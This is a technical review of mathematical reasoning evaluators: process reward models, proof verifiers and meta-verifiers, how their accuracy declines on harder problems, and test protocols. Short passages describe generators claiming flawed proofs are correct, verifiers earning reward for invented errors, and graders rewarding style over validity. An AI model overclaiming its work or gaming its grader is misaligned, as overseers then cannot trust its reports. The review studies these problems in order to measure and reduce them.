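The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an evaluator that approves everything, with a b of 100% and an a of 0, has an F1 of 0. A PRM produces scores, so testers need a threshold to turn them into verdicts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error.

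### Scores from grade school to olympiad

The table gives F1 for two PRMs and for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Zheng and colleagues used o1-mini as a critic, prompting it to check each solution without training it for the task. The PRM800K evaluator is the same one, trained on human labels, that did best in the earlier comparison of step labels.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
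|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM800K PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| o1-mini as a critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All three evaluators did worse as the problems got harder. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, o1-mini lost 12% of its score, the PRM800K evaluator 35% and the Math-Shepherd evaluator 50%. Unfamiliar problems can't be the only cause, because the PRM800K evaluator did better on GSM8K than on MATH, even though its step labels came only from MATH.

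Neither PRM was trained only on easy problems. PRM800K covers all five MATH levels, so the 18-point decline from MATH to Omni-MATH is the most relevant to transfer. An evaluator trained only on the easier levels, 1 to 3, might decline more.

Some newer evaluators' scores hardly decline as problems get harder. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reports scores of 74.7, 79.3, 73.9 and 75.3 on the four sets for a 14-billion-parameter evaluator, an average of 75.8. That is strong for its size, but others have scored higher. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists an average of 78.3 for Alibaba's older 72-billion-parameter PRM. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.4 for a 20-billion-parameter evaluator that writes out its reasoning, and o1-mini had already averaged 87.9 in 2024. None of these results comes from training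 only on easy problems. GPRM, for instance, learned from a stronger model's explanations and from difficult examples selected from PRM800K.

### Missed errors and rejected solutions

A falling F1 can mean that the evaluator misses more errors or that it rejects more sound solutions. The next table shows these separately. It includes the Llemma PRM that Sun and colleagues released with their easy-to-hard work, though it is unclear from the published comparisons whether this version was trained on levels 1 to 3 or on every level.

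| Evaluator | First error found, GSM8K | First error found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, GSM8K | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 32.4% | 14.2% | 91.7% | 73.0% |
| PRM800K PRM, on Qwen2.5-Math | 53.1% | 29.8% | 95.3% | 86.3% |
| PRM800K PRM, on Llemma | 36.7% | 35.4% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| o1-mini as a critic | 88.9% | 74.8% | 97.9% | 91.7% |

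The two PRM800K evaluators fail in opposite ways on hard problems. The one built on Qwen2.5-Math still accepts most sound solutions but finds far fewer errors than it does on easy problems. The one built on Llemma finds about as many errors as it does on easy problems but rejects more than two thirds of the sound solutions. Both were trained on the same collection of human labels, so the labels alone don't determine how an evaluator will fail. Missed errors are most harmful to someone who accepts solutions because the evaluator approved them, while false rejections are most harmful to someone looking for a generator's rare correct solutions.

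Longer solutions explain only a small part of the decline. Sound solutions average 5.1 steps in the GSM8K set and 7.4 in the Omni-MATH set. If the Qwen-based evaluator passed each valid step as reliably on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K, and its mistakes were independent, the extra steps would lower its acceptance rate from 95.3% to about 93%. The rate actually fell to 86.3%, so the evaluator also judged individual steps less accurately.

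These figures also count an evaluator as failing when it rejects a flawed solution but names the wrong step, so they don't directly give the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure for an evaluator that couldn't see the steps after the one it was judging. It found the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error altogether in 13.2%. About three quarters of its failures were mistakes about location, which matter when the evaluator must explain an error or reward individual steps but may do little harm when it only ranks whole solutions.

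Accuracy over all steps has the opposite weakness, since it can stay high while the evaluator gets worse at finding the first error. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 artificial chains of reasoning with seven to ten steps. The best model, Gemini 3.1, classified steps with 94.1% accuracy but identified the first unsupported step only 82.5% of the time. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar gap when models evaluated the work of AI agents that use tools. When Gemini 3 Flash moved to a harder set of tasks, its step accuracy fell by 2.9% and its accuracy at finding the first error fell by 16.8%.

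The first error also tends to come earlier in solutions to harder problems. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) found a strong relationship between its position and the problem's difficulty in 22,000 failed solutions, using automatic labels to locate the errors. An evaluator trained on solutions to easy problems could learn to expect errors late and accept the opening steps too readily. A tester can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for early and late errors.

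### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Zheng and colleagues also found that solutions with the right final answer are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problems are harder, which affects any test that uses final answers. The share of these solutions with a wrong step rose from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH, and it rose with difficulty for every generator. Some of these errors are gaps in justification, such as a missing condition, so they don't all make the argument worthless.

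The lower row of the table shows how a perfect step checker would score if a tester marked it by final answers. On Omni-MATH, the checker would correctly reject all 500 solutions with wrong answers. It would also correctly reject 259 of the 500 with right answers, but the tester would count these as mistakes.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
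| Apparent accuracy of a perfect checker | 98% | 91% | 84% | 74% |

A perfect evaluator would seem to lose 24 points of accuracy, while one that predicted final answers and ignored the reasoning could score 100% throughout. So neither a drop nor a steady score on an answer-based test proves whether an evaluator has become worse at judging reasoning. Best-of-n accuracy has the same problem because it also counts final answers.

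The finding also shows that outcome labels quickly become less reliable as problems get harder, even when an answer key exists. Almost all GSM8K solutions labelled 1 are sound, but slightly more than half of those on Omni-MATH are flawed. The flawed share on MATH is 18.8% across all five levels, and the share for levels 1 to 3 alone is unknown but probably lower.

### Do scores follow the reasoning or the answer?

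Step labels should make a PRM sensitive to flawed reasoning even when the answer is right. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval. Human raters, helped by automatic checks, judged whether each solution's steps were valid. The researchers compared scores from two PRMs, including the PRM800K evaluator in the tables above, with those judgements and with the correctness of the final answers.

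The scores correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was correct than with whether the steps were valid. Solutions that reached the right answer by flawed reasoning scored about as well as solutions that were correct throughout. Solutions with mostly good reasoning and a wrong answer scored almost as low as thoroughly bad ones.

The result for lucky guesses is more worrying. A mostly sound solution with a wrong answer usually contains a wrong step, so a PRM that uses the lowest step score should score it low. A lucky guess also contains a wrong step, so it should not score highly either. If this result holds on harder problems, where luckyguesses are much more common, PRMs will accept many flawed solutions that count as successes when only the answer is checked.

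Uesato and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on grade-school problems, where their ORM's predictions agreed with step labels more than with final-answer labels. But they compared judgements of individual steps, including early steps that come before any error, while Wang and colleagues compared scores for whole solutions. An evaluator could accept valid early steps and still fail to penalise a later error when the final answer is correct.

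### Whether a score of 0.8 means 80%

An evaluator is calibrated if its scores match the frequency with which solutions are correct. Of all the solutions it scores at about 0.8, about 80% should be sound. To test this, a researcher sorts solutions into groups by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that people judge sound. The expected calibration error averages the differences:

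Error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in group b − share sound in group b|

Here n_b is the number of solutions in group b and N is the total. A researcher should calculate this separately for each difficulty level, because overconfidence on hard problems can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones when the two are mixed.

Calibration can fail on hard problems even if the evaluator tells right from wrong as well as before, for the same reason that precision falls when correct samples become rare. Let p be the share of solutions that are sound on the easy problems where the evaluator is calibrated, and p′ the share on the hard ones. A score of s then corresponds to these odds of being sound:

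Odds on hard problems = [s / (1 − s)] × [p′ / (1 − p′)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose 60% of easy solutions are sound, and a score of 0.8 means an easy solution has an 80% chance of being sound. If only 30% of hard solutions are sound, the same score means a 53% chance, and if only 5% are, a 12% chance. Correcting for this wouldn't change the order of one problem's solutions, so best-of-n would return the same solution. It would change which solutions clear a fixed threshold, and it could also change a weighted vote.

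ProcessBench provides some evidence that adjusting the threshold helps only a little. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM on GSM8K, where it accepted 82.9% of sound solutions, and kept that threshold for the harder sets. On OlympiadBench the PRM accepted only 31.9%. With the best threshold for OlympiadBench, it accepted 48.1%, but its F1 rose only from 22.9 to 27.1, compared with 70.8 on GSM8K. A shift in the scale of the scores therefore explained less than a tenth of the decline in F1. The rest came from the PRM's weaker ability to separate good steps from bad ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

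A PRM trained on soft continuation labels predicts how often the completer would reach the correct answer from a given step. A score of 0.8 may therefore be accurate for that completer but too low for a stronger generator that recovers from more mistakes.

### How evaluators age

Generators improve after an evaluator's training ends, and stronger ones tend to make errors that are harder to spot. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects judges, which are evaluators that read two solutions and choose the better one. They used olympiad-style problems and two groups of generators. The weaker group, which was mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the problems in one attempt, and the stronger group solved 42% to 50%. Each pair of solutions contained one right and one wrong solution from the same generator.

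Three models were each trained as judges in three ways, using solutions from weaker generators. All nine judges were less accurate on solutions from stronger generators, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger generators' solutions instead raised accuracy on those solutions by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the weaker generators' solutions changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

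When a new generator appears, it may be enough to continue training an existing judge. Singh and colleagues also did this with three of the old judges, using the newer solutions. It gave one judge all the benefit of retraining from scratch, another most of it, and the third about half.

Part of the decline may come from the difficulty of the problems. A strong generator makes few mistakes on easy problems, so its pairs of right and wrong solutions probably come from harder ones. Although the experiment held the overall pool of questions fixed, changing the generator could still have changed the difficulty of the problems that supplied the pairs.

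New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new generators did. Singh and colleagues tested the judges on fresh solutions to training questions and on questions the judges hadn't seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. An evaluator's test set should therefore contain no training questions, even if their solutions are newly sampled.

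### Attempts to repair the drop

*Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* treats the decline as a distribution shift, meaning that the questions or solution steps differ from those in the training data. To address this, it shows the evaluator similar solved examples before the evaluator judges a step. The system converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest questions in a database and puts them, with their solutions, at the start of the prompt. It then searches the solutions to similar questions for steps like the one being judged. Restricting the search to similar questions matters because the letter p, for example, might stand for a prime number in one problem and a probability in another.

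The table compares F1 on ProcessBench with and without these examples.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar questions and steps | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Gain | 9.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 |

Retrieval helped on every set, but it helped most on the easiest. The gap between MATH and Omni-MATH narrowed from 16.6 to 13.8 points, so most of the decline remained. Adding similar questions alone raised the average to 65.0, which was most of the benefit. In an easy-to-hard setting, the database could contain only easy problems with reliable solutions, so the closest match to an olympiad problem might not be very similar.

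GPRM evaluates each step using the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and the steps that follow. Later steps can show that an odd-looking move was a useful detour or that the solver later corrected it. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, adding later steps cut the share of errors placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. The method suits complete solutions, but if it is used to guide generation, the generator must finish each candidate before the evaluator can score its steps.

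Pala and colleagues' evaluator first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it conflicts with the question or earlier steps, then uses those predictions to score the step. Trained on PRM800K, it averaged 65.2 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for the older evaluator trained on the same human labels, and its largest gain was 12.3 points on Omni-MATH. However, a version without the separate error predictions averaged 64.9, so nearly all the improvement must have come from other changes, such as the additional filtering of the training labels or the way the model outputs its verdict.

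More varied training solutions also seem to help. When Pala and colleagues added about 50,000 examples based on solutions by a weaker Mistral model, the average rose from 65.2 to 69.5. Adding 200,000 instead gave 68.75, so variety may have mattered more than quantity. An easy-to-hard project can do this without labels for hard problems by collecting solutions to its easy problems from several generators.

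### A test protocol

The test should measure how much accuracy the evaluator loses on hard problems and how much of that loss comes from training without labels for hard problems. This requires two evaluators built on the same model, with the same number of labels and the same generators. One trains on difficulty levels 1 to 3 and the other on levels 1 to 5.

1. Use unseen problems from levels 1 to 3 to decide when to stop training and which threshold to use. Then keep both evaluators and their thresholds fixed.
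2. Collect solutions to unseen problems at level 3, level 4, level 5 and olympiad level. Use the generator that supplied the training solutions and at least one newer generator. Limit the number of solutions per problem so that a few problems don't dominate.
3. Have people mark the first wrong step in each solution, and record separately whether the final answer is right. PRM800K and ProcessBench already supply such labels for older generators.
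4. For each level and generator, plot the share of flawed solutions accepted, the share rejected at the wrong step and the share of sound solutions rejected. Plot the calibration error and best-of-n accuracy beside them.

If the true false-positive rate is about 30%, a sample of 100 flawed solutions gives an estimate accurate to within about 9 percentage points, and a sample of roughly 320 narrows that to 5. These margins assume that each solution comes from a different problem.

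The second evaluator, trained with hard labels, helps separate the effect of harder problems from the effect of missing hard labels. Suppose both evaluators accept 12% of flawed solutions at level 3, but at level 5 the easy-trained one accepts 30% and the other 18%. The easy-trained evaluator's rate has risen by 18 percentage points, of which 6 would have occurred even with hard labels and 12 come from not having them. No comparable evaluator exists for problems that people can't label, so the olympiad results are the best available guide to how accurate the easy-trained evaluator is on those problems.

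These results would be signs of failure:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The easy-trained evaluator's false positives rise faster than the other's | Errors in hard solutions differ from those in the easy labels |
| Best-of-n accuracy holds steady while the evaluator finds fewer first errors | Final answers are hiding flawed reasoning |
| Lucky guesses score as highly as sound solutions | The evaluator is predicting answers instead of checking steps |
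| Far fewer than 80% of solutions scored at about 0.8 are sound | Thresholds chosen on easy problems are too lenient |
| The evaluator rejects most sound olympiad solutions | It treats unfamiliar or lengthy reasoning as wrong |
| False positives are higher for the newer generator at the same level | The training solutions are out of date |
| Always naming the most common error position does nearly as well | The evaluator has learned where errors usually occur, not how to recognise them |

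## Extending evaluators to problems people struggle to grade

Testing an evaluator at every level of difficulty requires people who can grade solutions at every level. Mathematicians already find it hard to grade solutions to olympiad problems, even with help they would not have on an unsolved problem.

### Experts agree less on harder problems

Doctoral-level experts marked the solutions in ProcessBench for Zheng and colleagues. They had passed an exam and only had to find the first wrong step in each solution, but they still hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which made their marking slower and less reliable. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions.

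Three experts marked each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. They discarded about 30% of all solutions. The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

| Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
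| Sound | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |

Length may explain part of the fall in agreement on flawed solutions, which average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, giving experts more steps to choose from. But agreement also fell on sound solutions, where the experts only had to agree that nothing was wrong. The table also overstates agreement because it leaves out the solutions the experts disputed most. If Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed on only about a third of the full set.

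Even the agreed grades can be wrong. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 human-graded solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed proofs that had received full marks but that a language model had rejected. Of the 10 proofs they reviewed for Gemini 3 Pro, 8 contained a critical error that the graders had missed. For GPT-5, 9 of 20 contained a critical error and another 9 a minor one. A much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, correctly identified a critical error in only 1 of 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. The reviewers began with a specific criticism of each proof, which made errors easier to find but may also have made the reviewers more likely to agree with the model.

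Human graders can still be more consistent than models when they have a good marking scheme. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions to be graded from 0 to 7. Two human graders gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76, where 1 is perfect, on a measure that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements most. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the human grades that closely. However, the inserted errors matched items in the marking scheme, so they were probably easier to grade consistently than a model's own mistakes.

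### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learns to grade proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a DeepSeek system that starts with expert grades for proofs and gradually replaces them with its own.

They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write and repeatedly revise proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a mostly sound one with small errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to list a proof's problems and give it a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is:

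1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a 0 gets full reward even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the verifier's written criticisms, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score supported by invented errors no longer earned full reward. The average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. Because the same meta-verifier was used in training, some of the improvement could come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that score highly without being better.

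The generator then trained on the verifier's scores. It had to write a proof and grade it honestly. Let R(proof) be the verifier's score for the proof and R(self) the reward for the generator's assessment of its own work. R(self) depends on how close the generator's score is to the verifier's and on the meta-verifier's opinion of the written assessment. Provided that the output follows the required format, the total reward is:

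R = 0.76 R(proof) + 0.24 R(self)

The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

When its proof fails, the generator gets some reward for admitting this and none for claiming that the proof is perfect. Without this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

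### Labelling harder proofs without people

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with this procedure:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the problem is real. A majority has to confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
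4. If no analysis finds a real problem, the label is 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the dataset.

Suppose three of eight analyses score a proof 0 and the other five score it 1, and the meta-verifier confirms two of the three criticisms. If the procedure requires two confirmed analyses, the label is 0, even though most analyses approved the proof. The verifier then trains on the new labels to find in one attempt the flaws it had previously found only occasionally.

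The procedure depends on it being easier to check a stated criticism than to find an unknown error. Huang and colleagues' review supports this, since people could confirm errors that the original graders had missed. But repeating the analysis can't reveal an error that the verifier never notices. If the verifier has a 5% chance of noticing an error in each analysis, 64 independent analyses will find it 96% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they will find it 47% of the time. If it is zero, the proof gets a label of 1, and training on it teaches the verifier to accept that kind of error.

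This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed its labels agreed well with experts, but they don't give an agreement rate or sample size, or say whether agreement fell on harder proofs.

The contest results are better evidence, because mathematicians graded the final proofs. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

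| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results were at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks. On the others, the generator usually identified real faults in its own work. The verifier's judgements therefore matched the experts' well on these 24 problems, though the hardest IMO-level problems remained difficult for the system.

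### Transfer, or new labels at each level?

DeepSeekMath-V2 does not show easy-to-hard generalisation in the sense that Sun and colleagues tested. From the start, Shao and colleagues used expert labels for hard problems from olympiads and team selection tests, and they tested on similar contests. Each training round also added labels for the latest proofs, whereas Sun and colleagues' evaluator never received labels for hard problems.

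Each round still requires some transfer, because the verifier learned from earlier proofs and the new labels are useful only if it can sometimes detect errors in newer, subtler ones. The method therefore replaces one large jump in difficulty with several small ones, which is sensible because generators transfer less well as the jump grows. But a wrong label in one round can make the verifier worse at labelling in the next.

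The contest results can't show how far such a chain could go without human help at the higher levels. To find out, researchers could start with expert scores for proofs of easy contest problems only, run the automatic procedure up to olympiad level, and compare its labels with expert grades after each round. Comparing the results with those of a verifier trained only once, on the easy proofs, would show how much the relabelling adds.

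### Proof graders trained on undisputed cases

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, reduced human labelling in another way. They had three language models make a total of five judgements on each proof, and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They grouped the proofs by problem source, writing method and generator, and had people check a sample from each group. They accepted 18 of the 30 groups they audited, in which people agreed with the models' labels 94.3% of the time on average. This took less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours or more to label the roughly 20,000 training examples by hand.

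This is a kind of easy-to-hard experiment, because the training set includes only proofs that the models labelled unanimously, while the test set also includes disputed ones. A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 238 human-graded test proofs rose from 72.5% to 82.4%, above GPT-5-mini's 74.6%. Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the disputed proofs separately, so it is unclear how much the model improved on them.

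The smaller, 8-billion-parameter verifier went from 71.6% to 76.8%. Its results by type of error imply that after training it rejected about 57% of the flawed proofs, up from 44%, and still accepted about 90% of the sound ones. But it missed too many errors to certify a proof on its own. If only 5% of a generator's proofs were sound, about 10% of those the verifier accepted would be sound.

How well the models graded proofs also depended on the proofs' source and style. Another model with the same starting point, trained on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from a collection called OPC, scored 82.0% on OPC's test but only 64.6% on Yang and colleagues' test. The second score was 7 points below the untrained model's, so training on accurate human labels from one source had made the model worse at grading proofs from another. On versions of the test proofs in the style of a forum post, a textbook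 or a research article, the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy was between 58.2% and 68.5%, and the benefit of training shrank from 5.2 points to between 1.5 and 3.3.

### Rejecting a proof when any check finds a flaw

Errors in difficult proofs are easy to overlook, so one check can find an error that most checks miss. Huang and colleagues therefore reject a proof if any check finds a flaw, a rule they call pessimistic verification. If each check has a 30% chance of spotting an error and the checks are independent, at least one of nine will spot it 96% of the time, but a majority will do so only 10% of the time. The rule also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 2% of the time, the proof will pass all nine only 83% of the time.

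In their progressive version, the model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On IMO-GradingBench, three such rounds raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%. The share of sound proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%, though people had probably graded some of those proofs as sound by mistake. Majority voting hardly changed the results, and Iyengar found the same when several language models judged short solutions.

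### From checkable answers to written proofs

An evaluator trained on problems with short answers could, in principle, use what it learned about valid steps to judge proofs. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LeanPRM* by training three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the same number of updates. One learned to solve problems with known answers, another learned from the human step labels in PRM800K, and the third learned from labelled steps in written proofs. The labels for the proof steps came from Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

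The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs it accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected. A model that guessed at random would score 50%.

| Model | IMO-GradingBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.8 | 37.1 |
| Trained to solve problems | 52.4 | 33.6 |
| Trained on PRM800K step labels | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| Trained on proof steps labelled with Lean | 66.4 | 72.8 |
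| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted only | 85.4 | 86.0 |

Learning to solve problems didn't teach the model to check proofs. Training on PRM800K raised the score on IMO-GradingBench by 3.2 points, about a quarter of the 12.6 points gained from training on proofs. It recovered a larger share of the gain on Hard2Verify, but some of that gain may come from learning the answer format. Scores below 50% there suggest that some models often gave malformed answers, which counted as wrong.

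The PRM800K model would be of little use for choosing proofs. It accepted about 79% of the IMO-GradingBench proofs, although human graders gave full marks to only 30%. When it chose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The model trained on proofs reached 35.9%, also a small improvement. PRM800K's labels cover every MATH level, so the failure didn't come from restricting them to easy problems. Valid steps in a short calculation apparently differ too much from those in a long proof for the training to transfer, at least in a model of this size.

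Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, got better results when the task changed less. They trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator on 18,774 solutions that a stronger model had labelled right or wrong. This evaluator then provided the only reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter generator on 3,000 mathematics problems, without access to the answers. The generator's average score on five competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. A version of the evaluator given the answers raised it to 43.2%, so withholding them did no harm. But the same 32-billion-parameter model, prompted but not trained further, raised the average to 41.9%, so training the evaluator added only 1.5 points.

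The generator also improved on physics, from 15.6% to 18.8%, after training only on mathematics. This doesn't show that the evaluator can judge physics, because it scored only mathematics solutions during that training. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained generators on open-ended requests, which have no right answer, but used a prompted model to judge the responses. Their experiments cover answers that a simple program can't check by matching, but don't show whether an evaluator trained on checkable answers can judge open-ended responses.

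### Grading research mathematics

Research proofs are longer than contest proofs, use more specialised results and may have only a few qualified readers. *First Proof*, a collection of research questions, addresses the shortage of readers by having the mathematicians who wrote the questions grade the answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that one false statement can make a proof unsound even if every later step follows correctly, and that the proof may show no obvious sign of the error.

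In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to expose such errors by having a language model rewrite a proof as separate blocks. Each block contains its assumptions, its conclusion and the reasoning between them. The model then checks each block, taking as given any results the block uses. In one IMO proof, a lemma established that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this result as if it showed that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second, and a checker given both statements can detect the mismatch.

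Their tests on research mathematics use 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and 16 *First Proof* answers in which experts had marked 24 errors. At any given precision, rewriting the proofs as blocks found more errors than asking the model to check the original text. With eight runs, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps in competition proofs, but the block method was clearly better on the longer research papers.

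The corrected papers provide a realistic test because their authors had overlooked the errors. But every paper in the set contains an error, so the results don't show how often the method would approve a sound one. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the authors never disclosed. Thousands of human grades exist for competition proofs, but too few are available for research proofs to measure how quickly evaluators' accuracy falls beyond olympiad level.

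### What Lean replaces and what it leaves

A proof in Lean states every definition and inference in a form that a program can check. If the program accepts it, the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, however difficult the proof is. Judging the reasoning doesn't require a learned evaluator, and a generator can't earn a reward by making a bad argument sound convincing. Seed-Prover, which writes such proofs, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary mathematical language.

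An example published by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues in October 2026 shows how the check works. A Claude model wrote a six-step proof, giving each step in both English and Lean. Lean accepted the first four steps but rejected the fifth, so the proof failed. In that step, the model had asserted without justification that conjugation by y leaves x unchanged (yxy⁻¹ = x), which is true only if x and y commute (xy = yx).

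Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that a − b is never negative is therefore true for Lean's natural numbers but false for ordinary subtraction. If a translator makes this kind of mistake, Lean can correctly verify a theorem nobody meant to prove. Reading a short statement and its definitions is far easier than checking a long proof, but the reader must understand both the mathematics and Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a language model for a similar job, checking that the English steps matched the formal ones.

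A rejection by Lean is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the fault may be in the translation. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had another model review 99 proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. They then removed the failures that seemed to come from the translation. They kept the two most common categories of mathematical error, but the reviewing model judged 13 of 30 rejected steps in those categories to be sound.

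Translation can also be slow. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that formalising research could take experts months or years, even with AI help, partly because Lean's libraries don't cover all of modern mathematics. This obstacle is shrinking as models get better at writing formal proofs. A more lasting limitation is that most work outside mathematics and software has no formal statement to prove. That work will still need learned evaluators, as will informal or unfinished mathematical arguments.

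### Do the experiments resemble supervision beyond human ability?

In the competition experiments, the evaluator receives no labels above a certain difficulty, which models one part of the problem well. But the researchers still had the labels they withheld, so Sun and colleagues could see that one training run had made their generator worse on hard problems.

MATH problems are also well within human ability, so levels 4 and 5 can't reproduce the main feature of problems that people can't mark, which is that human judgements would often be wrong. An evaluator trained on human labels might learn which solutions are valid or which solutions a person would accept. These are almost the same on easy problems, so the training labels can't reveal which one it has learned, but they differ on hard problems. If graders would miss the flaw in 40 out of 100 bad proofs, an evaluator that had learned validity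 would reject those 40, while one that had learned acceptance would approve them.

The usual benchmarks can't reliably distinguish between the two either. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) points out that research on proof graders has mostly tried to maximise agreement with human graders. On the 40 bad proofs, that measure would favour the evaluator that had learned acceptance. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained graders with reinforcement learning and found that they improved on measures of proof grading, but that their precision on problems with a final answer did not improve. They concluded that models often reward the style or procedure of a good proof instead of its validity. The lower accuracy of Yang and colleagues' verifier on other styles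 of proof is consistent with this.

Huang and colleagues' review gives some evidence against this worry. Strong models rejected proofs that people had given full marks and were often right, so they hadn't merely learned to copy human graders. But these were general-purpose models told to look for errors, and an evaluator trained only on human grades for easy problems might behave differently.

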